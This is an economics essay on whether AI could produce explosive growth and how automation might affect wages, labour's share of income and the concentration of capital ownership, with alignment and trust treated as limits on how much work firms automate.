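Erdil and Besiroglu include alignment problems among nine possible obstacles to explosive growth, and conclude that the nine do not decisively rule it out. In a growth model, AI that people cannot trust acts like a cap on the share of tasks that firms automate. A drug company might let AI design compounds and analyse trials, but still want a doctor to decide whether a patient should get the drug, because a hidden mistake could kill someone. If 10 percent of tasks are like this, the economy faces the same ceiling as if AI were not clever enough to do them.

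Having to check AI's work can limit output even more than keeping some tasks for people. Suppose AI instantly does each job that used to take a person an hour, but a person has to spend six minutes checking the result. Even if the whole workforce does nothing but check, output can rise only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold when people keep a tenth of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. At that elasticity, extra machines can partly make up for scarce human work, but they can't shorten the six-minute check. Firms could check only a sample of the work, or use one AI system to check another, but both options already require some trust in AI.

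Growth forecasts that assume alignment leave out both the risk of catastrophe and the limit on growth that comes from people having to stay involved. If the assumption is wrong, that limit can make the forecasts too high even if no catastrophe happens.

Growth also depends on whether firms trust their AI, even if that trust is mistaken. If a system is aligned but nobody can demonstrate it, careful firms will keep employing people, and the economy will grow more slowly than the model predicts. Firms that wrongly trust a misaligned system will hand over every task, and output will grow as fast as predicted until something goes wrong. A few years of rapid growth would therefore be poor evidence that alignment had been solved. Competition makes misplaced trust more likely, since a firm that skips safety checks can undercut one that pays for them.

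### When AI does the research

Trust matters most in research on AI itself, where the feedback could be fastest. In the column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues trace the idea of this feedback to the mathematician Irving J. Good, who wrote in 1966 that an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines. They add that Anthropic and OpenAI now explicitly plan to use their current models to develop the next ones.

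Research on AI software shows how the feedback works. Suppose that better software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If doubling the researchers eventually brings 1.2 further doublings of software efficiency, each round is larger than the last and progress accelerates. If it brings only 0.8, each round is smaller than the last, and the process stops after five doublings in total, including the first, for a 32-fold improvement. The outcome depends on whether AI adds researchers faster than good ideas become harder to find.

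In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this to a network of research fields. An advance in one field can make research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. They call this the technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to research, even if progress in software alone would not be enough.

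Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. In it, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of research elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, a date at which the model's growth becomes infinite. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

That last condition depends on alignment. If people permanently kept some essential research tasks, total research effort would have a ceiling, just as output does in Jones's example. In the simulation, AI does all software research, including deciding how to train and test its successors, which is perhaps the last job a cautious laboratory would hand over. If people spent three months examining each new model before letting it build the next one, there could be at most four generations a year, however quickly the AI worked.

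Other researchers doubt that the loop would be this strong, even with fully trusted AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research AI does with a given amount of computing. In the usual model, efficiency can substitute for capability. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible. Similarly, a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher might never have the idea that one excellent researcher would.

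Adding researchers may also speed up progress less than the models assume, because some research has to happen in order. A scientist often can't design the second experiment before seeing the result of the first. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in growth models, each doubling of researchers generally speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Its author still thinks automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion, but that it would happen later. Experiments also need computing power, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists shortages of computing power and training data among the things that may slow software progress.

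The size of each obstacle probably varies by field. Benjamin Jones (2025), a Northwestern University economist (not the Jones of the weak-link article), models the gain from AI in any area of research as depending on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. AI could therefore transform software design but speed up cancer research far less, because clinical trials are slow. A fast feedback loop in software would make the whole economy grow explosively only if its benefits reached fields that depend on laboratories, factories and patients.

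### Forecasts for the next few decades

Jones finds two extreme scenarios plausible over the next 25 to 30 years. In one, AI takes over software engineering, then AI research, then most other work, and growth accelerates, in some models to more than 10 percent a year. In the other, AI resembles earlier inventions. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the computer permanently changed that rate. Jones adds that 2 percent growth would not prove AI unimportant, because ideas get harder to find and growth might have slowed without a new general-purpose technology.

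Jones expects something between these extremes. Weak links slow the effects of AI without eliminating them, and growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He also says that nobody knows what automating intelligence will do. Jones had finished the article when Anthropic approached him about a job. He has been a paid employee of the company, on leave from Stanford, since the end of June 2026.

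Jones's model and the one by Davidson and colleagues differ mainly over timing. Both have bottlenecks, and in both, growth can accelerate a great deal once the last bottlenecks are gone. Jones thinks the remaining tasks could take decades to automate, while the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues starts with the most important research tasks already automated.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas respond to AI industry predictions such as that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. They believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, but they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they say this is not a forecast.

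They first advise thinking about levels before growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting average growth of 4.7 percent a year. Average growth of 16.6 percent would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Since growth starts from about 2 percent and would take time to speed up, it would have to exceed these averages in later years.

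Moll and Imas accept that a textbook model can produce an explosion. They argue that it does so only under five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
- Somebody can afford to buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
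- AI automates research, so that technology advances explosively.

The second assumption concerns the spending problem from the weak-link example, where the automated tasks shrank from 90 to 8 percent of spending. The fourth, on cyber incidents, comes closest to addressing alignment, but criminals with perfectly obedient AI can cause such incidents as easily as AI that acts on its own. A lack of trust would affect the first assumption, because firms that don't trust AI won't automate quickly.

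Moll and Imas's claim that double-digit growth requires all five assumptions goes a little too far. Erdil and Besiroglu's model reaches 30 percent growth without any improvement in technology, as long as AI workers are cheap and can do every job, so automated research is one route to double-digit growth but not a requirement. Moll and Imas have a stronger case on the first two assumptions, because the same model assumes that AI can replace people everywhere, including in jobs where customers want a human.

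Moll and Imas have also bet money that American output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet only partly tests their view, because they would win even if growth reached 12 percent, which they consider extremely unlikely, or if a catastrophe caused output to collapse. They decline to argue about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100, so someone could accept their whole case and still agree with Erdil and Besiroglu that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

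Central bankers have started to consider the same possibilities. On 16 November 2026, Kevin Warsh, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told a conference in San Francisco that "super intelligence" could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average. Rugaber (2026) explains in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that the Fed uses this term for AI in general because of an executive order by President Trump, so Warsh was not talking only about AI that far exceeds the best humans.

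In the most optimistic scenario reported in Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026), growth stays above its long-run average, workers and owners of capital both gain, and the country remains close to full employment. In another, growth is also high, but AI displaces enough workers to raise unemployment. In the third, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall and the economy slows, then recovers without the productivity gains. Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and said that productivity growth had been reasonably strong but had not yet clearly surged.

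According to EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026), Warsh bases his case for faster growth on the research loop. He said that electricity and the internal combustion engine led to decades of further inventions but did not automate the creation of ideas, which AI might do. He also cited estimates that American research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s while the productivity of research has fallen by even more. On those figures, AI would have to make up for a long decline before it could raise growth.

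None of the three scenarios involves AI that works against its users, though Warsh warned that AI empowers bad actors and said the Fed is watching for weaknesses in infrastructure. He also said that "humans must be the deciders". If firms took that literally and kept a person in charge of every decision, deciding would remain a human task, and the ceilings described above would limit the growth he hopes for.

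### A survey of economists and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners surveyed people on these questions between October 2025 and February 2026, with Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Otto Kuusela as lead authors. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with exceptionally accurate records, and 401 members of the public. They first gave their overall forecasts, then forecast the same quantities under three scenarios of AI progress by 2030 and estimated how likely each scenario was.

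In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all five-day programming jobs and speed up research in automated laboratories. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can work in any home or factory. On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent.

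Despite expecting so much of AI, the median respondent in every group forecast American growth of only 2.5 percent a year, compared with the usual official and private forecasts of about 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. In the rapid scenario, the experts forecast growth of around 4 percent by 2050, while the economists' median is 3.5 percent. The economists also expect 55 percent of adults to be in the labour force by then, down from about 62 percent today, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80 percent of wealth. The researchers compare these changes with the boom after the Second World War, the years before most women had paid jobs, and the inequality of the 1930s.

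The economists' figures imply that the American economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 in the rapid scenario than in their all-things-considered forecast. Jones's formula gives the same gain if AI perfectly automates 20 percent of tasks and nobody changes jobs. But in the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most tasks. The median economist must therefore expect that businesses will leave much of this ability unused for decades, or that the remaining tasks will be severe bottlenecks. Respondents' written explanations mention both, along with shortages of energy and chips.

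Noahpinion's *Roundup #80*, a blog post that discusses the survey, calls it odd that even the AI experts' most optimistic scenario has growth of just 5.3 percent. It concludes that none of the groups thinks any amount of AI capability would bring an economic take-off, and suggests that people in rich countries may be running out of things to want. The survey doesn't quite support the conclusion about take-off, because the rapid scenario stops short of full automation and the medians don't show how much growth the more optimistic respondents expect. Economists' 80 percent range for growth in that scenario is 1.0 to 7.0 percent a year.

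The survey also finds that experts' long-run growth forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about how much powerful AI would do for the economy once it arrived, rather than how likely it is to arrive. If so, the forecasts will not converge just because AI passes more tests. Economists would learn more from seeing how much work firms hand over to AI that can already do it, which depends partly on trust.

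The researchers told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay its use. AI counts as having a capability only if it can do the job "as inexpensively and as reliably as humans today". The paper's summaries of the three scenarios do not mention safety, alignment or catastrophe. The word "reliably" covers a small part of the alignment assumption, since a system that sabotages its work is not reliable. But it does not specify whose instructions the AI follows or what a system that does its daily tasks well might do with more power, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether the AI in the scenario was safe.

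Some economists who wrote about extreme outcomes mentioned existential risk from AI, the collapse of society and war. They had little chance to express these worries in the policy questions, because none of the six proposals was mainly about making AI safer, although a tax on computing might have slowed AI down. The other five were job retraining, better unemployment insurance, a universal basic income, a job guarantee and a large public programme to speed up AI research. Retraining was the most popular among the economists, with 72 percent in support.

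Reporting forecasts as a median and an 80 percent range can also hide a serious risk. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI destroys the economy by 2050. This lowers her expected output for that year by 5 percent, but it moves her median growth forecast only slightly, to what would otherwise have been her 47th percentile. The catastrophe falls below her 80 percent range, which leaves out the worst tenth of outcomes. Her survey answers could therefore be almost the same as those of an economist who thinks AI is perfectly safe.

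## Wages and labour's share of income

Wages may not rise even if the economy grows at 5 or 30 percent a year. When aligned AI can do people's work, wages depend on which tasks it has taken over and on how much capital there is per worker. Labour's share of income can fall towards zero even while wages rise.

### More machines doing the same jobs

Suppose owners of capital receive 40 percent of income, and capital per worker then grows 100-fold with no change in what machines can do. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is a constant σ, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share changes by a factor of 100^((σ − 1)/σ). With an elasticity of 2, this factor is 10, so the ratio goes from 40:60 to 400:60 and capital's share rises to 87 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the factor is 0.01 and capital's share falls below 1 percent.

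| Elasticity | Capital's share | Labour's share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 87% | 13% | 21 times | 4.6 times |
| Infinite | 98.5% | 1.5% | 41 times | unchanged |

Workers' share of income is far smaller with an elasticity of 2 than with 0.5, but they earn more because their 13 percent comes from a vastly larger economy. In the last row, machines are perfect substitutes for workers, so an extra worker adds as much output as before and the wage doesn't change.

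Wages do not fall in any row. With constant returns to scale and only two inputs, more capital never makes a worker less productive. Wages can collapse only if machines become able to do tasks that previously required people.

### The race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides production into many small tasks, which machines take over in order of complexity. Once machines can do a task, a unit of capital does as much of it as a worker. Automation lets plentiful machines do more tasks, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes each worker less valuable. Without new investment, wages rise at first and later fall.

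Wages can fall a long way before machines can do everything. If there are ten units of capital for each worker, every task gets the same amount of input, from machines or people, once machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks. Workers are then no scarcer than machines relative to the tasks each does, so a worker earns no more than a machine. In an example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between tasks, wages fall by about 85 percent as the automated share of tasks rises from 83 to 91 percent. Only people can do the remaining 9 percent, but there are too many workers for these bottleneck tasks to keep wages up. The automated share at which workers stop earning more than machines depends only on the amount of capital per worker, not on the elasticity.

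Investment raises the share of tasks that machines can do before labour stops being scarce. With 100 units of capital per worker, labour stays scarce until machines can do 99 percent of tasks. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With the values that Korinek and Suh choose for their simulations, capital can grow by at most 18 percent a year in the long run. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow by 2 percent a year. If they take over 9 percent, wages grow by 18 percent a year, the fastest possible rate. Automation faster than that slows wage growth, and if machines take over more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages collapse.

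When the rate is between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow forever but more slowly than output, so labour's share goes to zero. (The printed proposition has the share going to one in this range, which cannot be right if wages grow more slowly than output.)

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- In business as usual, 1 percent of the remaining tasks are automated each year, and output and wages both grow by about 2 percent.
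- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete, while growth settles at 18 percent a year.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three.
- In the fourth scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has made workers scarce again.

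The 5-year and 20-year figures come from an estimate the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. With the model's parameters, the wage after a collapse is about 64 percent below its starting level. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes that economic policy has to be adaptive because the outcome depends on two unknowns, how complex human work is and how fast AI improves.

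Two additions to the model push wages in opposite directions. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, investment eventually has diminishing returns. Even under business as usual, wages then peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years. If AI also automates research, better technology raises the productivity of both people and machines, and wages can grow without limit even after they collapse.

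The model also allows society to reserve for people some tasks that machines could do. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government maximizing wage growth would start holding back automation after year 14. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it could.

Distrust of AI would have a similar effect, because it would also keep people doing tasks that AI could do. Assuming that alignment is solved therefore tends to raise forecasts of output and lower forecasts of wages. A forecaster who makes this assumption wrongly may underestimate wages, provided that the unsolved problem leads people to use AI cautiously and does not cause a catastrophe.

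### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, apply a similar task model to the American economy over the next few years. They give three scenarios without assigning probabilities to them. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026, and Korinek and Jones both work for the company.

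In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. Each scenario specifies how much of this work AI can do, how much of it firms hand over to AI, how large the savings are, how often AI replaces workers rather than helping them, and how many new tasks appear. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. People who lose cognitive jobs must look for work elsewhere, and in the extreme scenario, searching outside their own group of occupations is only 4 percent as effective as searching within it.

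| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
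| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income is 45 percent instead of about 60 percent, but the economy is 32 percent larger, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. The average wage of people with jobs is 9.7 percent higher, but fewer people have jobs. Nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore the income of cognitive workers and still leave everyone else better off.

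As in the earlier model, the wage results depend heavily on how much capital investors add when its rental price rises. In the main version, a 1 percent rise in the rental price increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. If supply increases by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9 percent lower than without AI. If investors supply any amount of capital at the existing price, the average wage ends up 30 percent higher than without AI.

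Unemployment among cognitive workers depends on how quickly their wages fall. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted at once, they would be 42 percent lower than without AI, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The estimate that nearly one in five would be unemployed assumes that wages close half of the gap to that level each year.

Even the extreme scenario falls well short of superintelligence. In that scenario, AI does nearly half of cognitive work, and the model leaves out advances in robotics. The large pay rise for electricians and care workers depends on that omission. Robots that could do their jobs would eliminate both the pay rise and the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into.

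The paper mentions neither superintelligence nor alignment, and lists catastrophic risks among the things it omits. Its extreme scenario still requires considerable trust in AI, because AI does 90 percent of its tasks without a worker alongside. *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), an Axios report on the scenarios, notes that three Anthropic researchers had warned the evening before that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Brown also reports that the labour share hit a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The paper starts from a conventional figure of 60 percent, so the two figures probably measure the share differently.

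### When computing power can replace any skill

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, examines where wages end up in the long run. The paper's two main assumptions are that AI can do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

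Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which can stay fixed in quantity without holding back growth. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. In the simplest case, where all work is of this kind, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power that would be needed to replicate everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of computing. People and computers now simply add to each other. A worker earns A times the computing power that she saves.

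Suppose that replicating everyone's work would take 100 units of computing power. Labour's share of income is half if the economy has 100 units, and 1 percent if it has 9,900. The wage is the same in both cases because each worker still saves the same amount of computing. Wages can therefore stay the same while labour's share falls toward zero as the rest of the economy grows.

The limit may be far off. Restrepo puts the capacity of today's computers at 10^21 operations a second, and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. If AI needs as much computing as the lower estimate for a brain, replicating 8 billion people would take about 80,000 times today's capacity. Capacity would have to reach about 8 million times today's level before labour's share fell to 1 percent. More efficient AI would bring that point much closer.

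Restrepo also shows that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it, because workers could withdraw as a group into a zone without AI and produce exactly as they used to. If they could produce more there than they earn outside, a competitive economy would already have arranged production that way, so they cannot be earning less than before.

This guarantee depends on the assumption that skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. Workers also need land, buildings and machines, and workers in an AI-free zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse to the level that people would earn with no machines at all. The two models are therefore more similar than their conclusions suggest. In both, wages cannot fall below what people can produce unaided, but that is much less than people earn today. Restrepo accepts that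 the argument breaks down if other resources are scarce, but expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

How wages change on the way to the long run depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, AI takes over work gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay. Workers whose last remaining task becomes automatable always take a pay cut in this case, because they have no other task to move to.

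The AI systems in Restrepo's model need no human "input, guidance, or effort", so the model includes no cost of supervising them. If AI also does scientific research, technology keeps improving and wages grow with it, but labour's share of income still goes to zero.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of another copy

Some economists argue that people will always have paid work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 contracts or 100 letters in an hour, while a person can produce one contract or four letters. If the person writes four letters, the AI system saves 2.4 minutes, enough to draft four more contracts. The person's hour is then worth four contracts, though she could have drafted only one herself.

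The argument depends on opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by using a resource one way rather than another. The AI system's time is scarce in this example, so spending an hour on letters leaves it an hour less for contracts. Jan Kulveit objects that an owner who wants both can start another copy. The opportunity cost of the letters is then only the cost of running that copy. The person's hour is worth $40 if an hour of AI time is worth $1,000, but only 4 cents if another copy costs $1 an hour to run.

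Kulveit accepts that comparative advantage would still hold in a world with superintelligence, but the resulting wage could be one ten-thousandth of the legal minimum. Even that wage might disappear, because explaining a task to a person and waiting for the result could cost an employer more than the work is worth. Employers don't hire five-year-olds for office work for the same reason, even though a five-year-old must have a comparative advantage in something.

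The main reply is that copying software is nearly free, but running it takes chips and electricity that could be used for something else. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this argument. Human work that saves computing power has a positive value as long as that computing power has other uses.

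In Restrepo's model, the wage equals the cost of the computing needed to replicate a person's work, which is the same as the cost of running Kulveit's extra copy. Restrepo and Kulveit differ over how high that cost will be. Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 AI worker would cost about 43 cents an hour if its hardware ran day and night for four years. That is far below any wage in a rich country, but the estimate covers only desk work and uses prices from before a surge in demand for such workers.

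A sudden AI breakthrough could make computing very expensive for a while. Korinek and Suh model one that lets AI do many new tasks before anyone has built the chips to run it. At first, computing power earns as much as the workers it could replace. As investors build more, both its price and wages fall. Once AI has fully taken over the new tasks, wages start to rise again, while the return on computing keeps falling until it matches the return on other capital. Scarce computing can therefore protect wages during a transition, but the scarcity is temporary because people and machines can keep producing chips.

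Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect human work to keep some value, but not to expect a wage that someone could live on.

### Work that customers want people to do

Demand for human service could do more to support wages, because customers who want a person won't accept an AI system instead. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to keep human, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. With enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when machines could do every job.

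They also give reasons why such jobs might not last. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it could become hard to justify keeping human judges, who make more mistakes. And a robot priest might become indistinguishable from a human one, perhaps by making a few deliberate errors.

Restrepo is more sceptical about the "human touch". He doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI one were as skilled as the world's best, always available and knew the patient perfectly. In his model, enough computing power makes up for a lack of human warmth. People may still do some hospitality and entertainment work, but only because they do it more cheaply than computers could, so wages in these jobs have the same limit as elsewhere.

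That limit on wages follows from the assumption that AI can replicate every service. If people value a service partly because a human performs it, as with a friend's wedding speech or a chess match between two people, no amount of computing can replicate it, and the limit disappears. Wages would then depend largely on how much of their income people spend on such services as they get richer.

Suppose that people spend a constant 20 percent of their income on services that only humans can provide, and that these services come to provide all wages. If output grows tenfold, total wages will be twice today's output. Labour's share will have fallen from 60 percent today to 20 percent, but total wages will be more than three times as high as they are now.

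The proportion would probably change, however. Suppose machine-made goods become 100 times as plentiful while the amount of human service stays the same. People would spend 96 percent of their income on human services if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, but only about 2 percent if it is 2. Nobody knows which value is more realistic when goods are very cheap. Current spending habits are a poor guide because most services people now buy from humans have no good machine-made alternative.

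Even strong demand for human company, performance and care would not help all workers equally, because some people are better at these jobs than others. If millions of displaced workers entered these jobs, they would also compete with one another for customers. The customers would need an income too. If most of it came from capital, the pay of a waiter or a violinist would depend on how widely people owned capital and how many hours of other people's time the owners wanted to buy.

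## Who owns the capital after full automation

If wages shrink to a small part of national income, people's incomes will depend mainly on how much capital they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would concentrate wealth among ever fewer people unless governments redistributed it on a large scale. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future.

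### Why accumulation used to correct itself

As long as the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is below 1, adding machines raises wages and shrinks capital owners' share of income. Rich people who all invest heavily therefore lower the returns on one another's investments.

Trammell and Patel compare owners of capital to people who own all the oases in a desert. Any one owner can earn more by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls, and everyone who buys water benefits.

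For evidence, they cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Most innovation has also aimed to save labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck. If robots and workers could do the same jobs, a firm with 1,000 robots and 100 workers would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1 percent more productive as from making the workers 1 percent more productive.

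Piketty's main evidence to the contrary comes from Britain and France in the mid-20th century, when capital was scarcer relative to output and its share of income fell instead of rising. But both governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. A 2014 study by Rognlie also finds that excluding housing and properly accounting for depreciation and prices reverses the pattern.

### When ownership decides income

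In a footnote to the essay, Trammell and Patel add that full automation, as they use the term, also requires abundant capital. People could still work, perhaps for very high wages, but production would not require their labor. An extra robot could produce without a worker, so robots would stay valuable as their number grew, and nearly all income would go to their owners.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everybody's wealth consisted of shares in one fund that owned all the world's capital, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as wages became a smaller share of income. The highest on record for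 any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

The actual outcome would probably be more unequal, because poorer households tend to own capital that would gain less from automation. Among the poorer half of Americans, about half of all wealth is real estate, usually a home, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to the production of chips, robots or energy. Stocks would gain much more, but 42 percent of Americans own none. The wealthiest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded stock, and the poorer half own 1 percent. These figures imply a Gini coefficient of about 0.9 for stocks. Trammell and Patel's calculation assumes equal holdings within each wealth group, which can only understate inequality. The result is therefore a strict minimum, although they warn that it is not.

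Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income could rise a long way and then stop. It reaches 100 percent only if machines and workers are perfectly interchangeable or if capital grows without limit. Investors keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation plus the return they require for delaying consumption. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year, largely because better models replace it, and savers require 3 percent, a machine must earn 33 percent a year. If land or energy becomes scarce and the return drops below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

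Scarce land or energy could stop accumulation, but the 33 percent hurdle is misleading. Hardware becomes obsolete because new hardware is cheaper or better. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and does work worth $30,000 a year, and an equally good one costs $70,000 a year later. The first owner's robot has lost $30,000 in value, but the next buyer earns a 43 percent return instead of 30 percent. Returns can therefore rise even as hardware becomes obsolete, unless the value of the robots' work falls as fast as their price.

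The value of their work could fall that fast if people ran out of uses for what machines make. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell pointed out that Moore's law can be read as the value of computation halving every 18 months. He still expects new products to sustain demand for machines. A Mongolian centuries ago who imagined only better yurts, yogurt and horses might have predicted that rich people would spend nearly all their money on singers. But people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

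Even if Albrecht is right that capital's share of income will stay below 100 percent, inequality could be extreme. If that share were 75 percent and capital were distributed as stocks are today, the wealthiest 1 percent would receive at least 40 percent of all income.

### How the gap keeps widening

Trammell and Patel expect that if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and avoided sudden losses, inequality would settle at a very high level, such as a Gini coefficient of 0.95. Differences in saving rates would push it higher.

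In a hypothetical example, two owners each start with $1 million and earn 20 percent a year. One saves 90 percent of the return, so her fortune grows by 18 percent a year. The other saves 60 percent, so his grows by 12 percent. At first he spends $80,000 a year and she spends $20,000, but after 27 years she is spending more than he is. After 50 years she has $3.9 billion and he has $289 million, so his share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to 7 percent. Before full automation, heavy saving by people like her would have lowered returns and raised wages, but in a fully automated economy it does neither.

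Unequal returns have a similar effect. If both owners saved 90 percent of their income but he earned a return of only 15 percent, she would be seven times as rich after 50 years. Large investors can often earn more because they can buy shares in fast-growing young companies before the public can. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel expect this trend to continue if companies' value comes increasingly from secret technology, which small investors cannot assess. They add that extreme inequality would give firms less reason to go public, since ordinary savers would have little money to invest.

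Trammell sounded less worried about this in the interview with Patel. He noted that public companies still make up well over 80 percent of the market value of sizeable American companies. He also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon, and guessed that AI would make it easier for small investors to own part of the whole economy.

New fortunes currently offset some of the concentration of wealth, because some founders and early employees of successful start-ups did not start out rich. That would end once AI systems replaced entrepreneurs, because the systems would be capital that their owners could leave to their heirs.

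The other historical check on great fortunes is that somebody eventually spends them. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, told Patel that tycoons have usually wanted admiration and ended up buying things or building libraries. Patel replied that if even a few people never tired of accumulating, their wealth would grow fastest and their preferences would come to determine what the economy produced. Trammell added that such people already exist, but their heirs have squandered the fortunes or foundations have spent them. People could prevent that by living much longer or by putting their money in lasting trusts.

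Inheritance would matter more in an automated economy because young people could no longer save from wages. Trammell and Patel argue that a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. They expect more owners to set up trusts that stop their descendants from spending quickly, and they expect charitable foundations to grow. American foundations generally have to spend 5 percent of their assets each year, but this would hardly slow their growth if their investments returned many times that.

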